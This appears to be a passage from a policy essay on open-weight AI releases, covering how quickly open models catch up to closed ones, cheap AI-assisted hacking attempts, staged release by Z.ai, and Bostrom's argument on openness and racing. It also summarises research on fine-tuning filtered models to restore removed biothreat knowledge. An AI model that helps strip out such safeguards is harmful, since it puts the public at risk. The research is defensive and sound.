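AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. The lag was six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025, but had shrunk to four to seven months when AISI measured it in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and by September regarded GLM-5.3 as having similarly strong abilities, so defenders had about five months to find flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them.

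Lower prices help attackers too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models. AISI found that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress on average, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude, and only one needs to succeed. Defenders can make the same savings when they search for flaws.

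In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026) is right that withholding one closed model only delays the spread of its abilities, but he goes too far when he argues that open-weight models had already made the debate about withholding Mythos moot. The selected organisations had time to find thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared.

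GLM-5.3 therefore probably adds risk by helping attackers who could not build exploits themselves or get a closed model to help. The size of this added risk is unknown. Organisations that install fixes quickly may even end up safer, while those that rarely update their software face more attackers.

### Can developers make a release safer?

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one of the most promising methods, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they first filtered out documents that could help with biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training these models on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats.

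The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times better than earlier attempts to make finished models safe. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. EleutherAI publishes open models and would like them to be safe, but it published the filtered models too, so others can repeat the tests.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that it gets from a prompt or a search tool. The filtered models were also far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, and a larger model might be better at working out what the filter removed.

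Filtering also suits biology better than computer security. Most people never need a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers want help with software flaws because they have to fix them. Filtering out knowledge of those flaws would make the model worse at its ordinary work. According to *Media Monitor*, a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering.

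Many experts instead favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more open as people gain confidence in its safety. Z.ai tried a brief version with GLM-5.3, giving selected partners access first and delaying the weights by about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds.

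Z.ai also said only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions. It can enforce that on its own service, but not on copies of the model that other people run. Lambert notes that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Criminals will ignore that condition, even if large banks obey it. The delay did more good than the licence because it gave partners time to fix flaws.

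### Do open releases make developers race?

A developer that takes extra time for safety risks losing its lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how openness would affect the decision whether to take that time. He thought openness would probably be mostly beneficial in the short term, but found its medium- and long-term effects more complicated. He was mainly concerned about the later stage, when developers get close to AI that could exceed human abilities.

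Suppose the leading developer is $L$ months ahead and wants to spend $s$ months on extra safety work before it continues. It can do so without losing its place only if

$$s < L$$

A developer that is eight months ahead of its rivals can spend five months on safety work and stay ahead. If openness cuts its lead to three months, it has to skip some of that work or let a less careful rival pass. Bostrom also thought that openness at this stage makes it harder for one group to take control of the technology and lets outsiders help with safety. He therefore distinguished sharing safety methods, which helps everyone, from sharing the science and code behind a model's abilities, which can make the race closer.

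Events since 2025 support the first part of his argument, that the size of a developer's lead limits how much its caution can achieve. Anthropic was far enough ahead in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview from the public while defenders used it. By September, an open-weight model had caught up on some of the same tasks, so further delay would have helped defenders much less.

They are weaker evidence that openness caused the lead to shrink. Anthropic had not published Mythos, so Z.ai couldn't have downloaded it. Z.ai may have learned from other Chinese developers' open releases, but it also did its own training. Weights reveal less than the code and science Bostrom had in mind, because a rival can run a downloaded model without knowing how to train a better one. Rivals can also try to learn through distillation, even from closed models.

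Open releases have sometimes spurred competitors, as when xAI set out to beat Kimi K3, though an equally capable closed model might have provoked the same response. Competition also doesn't always make developers more open. Meta responded to it partly by keeping its best model closed.

The close race also hasn't made every developer less careful. Axios reports that some American laboratories slowed releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. Yet Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's plan echoed the language of Project Glasswing, which suggests that cautious practices can also spread between rivals. Z.ai waited about two weeks, compared with the roughly five months that Anthropic's partners had.
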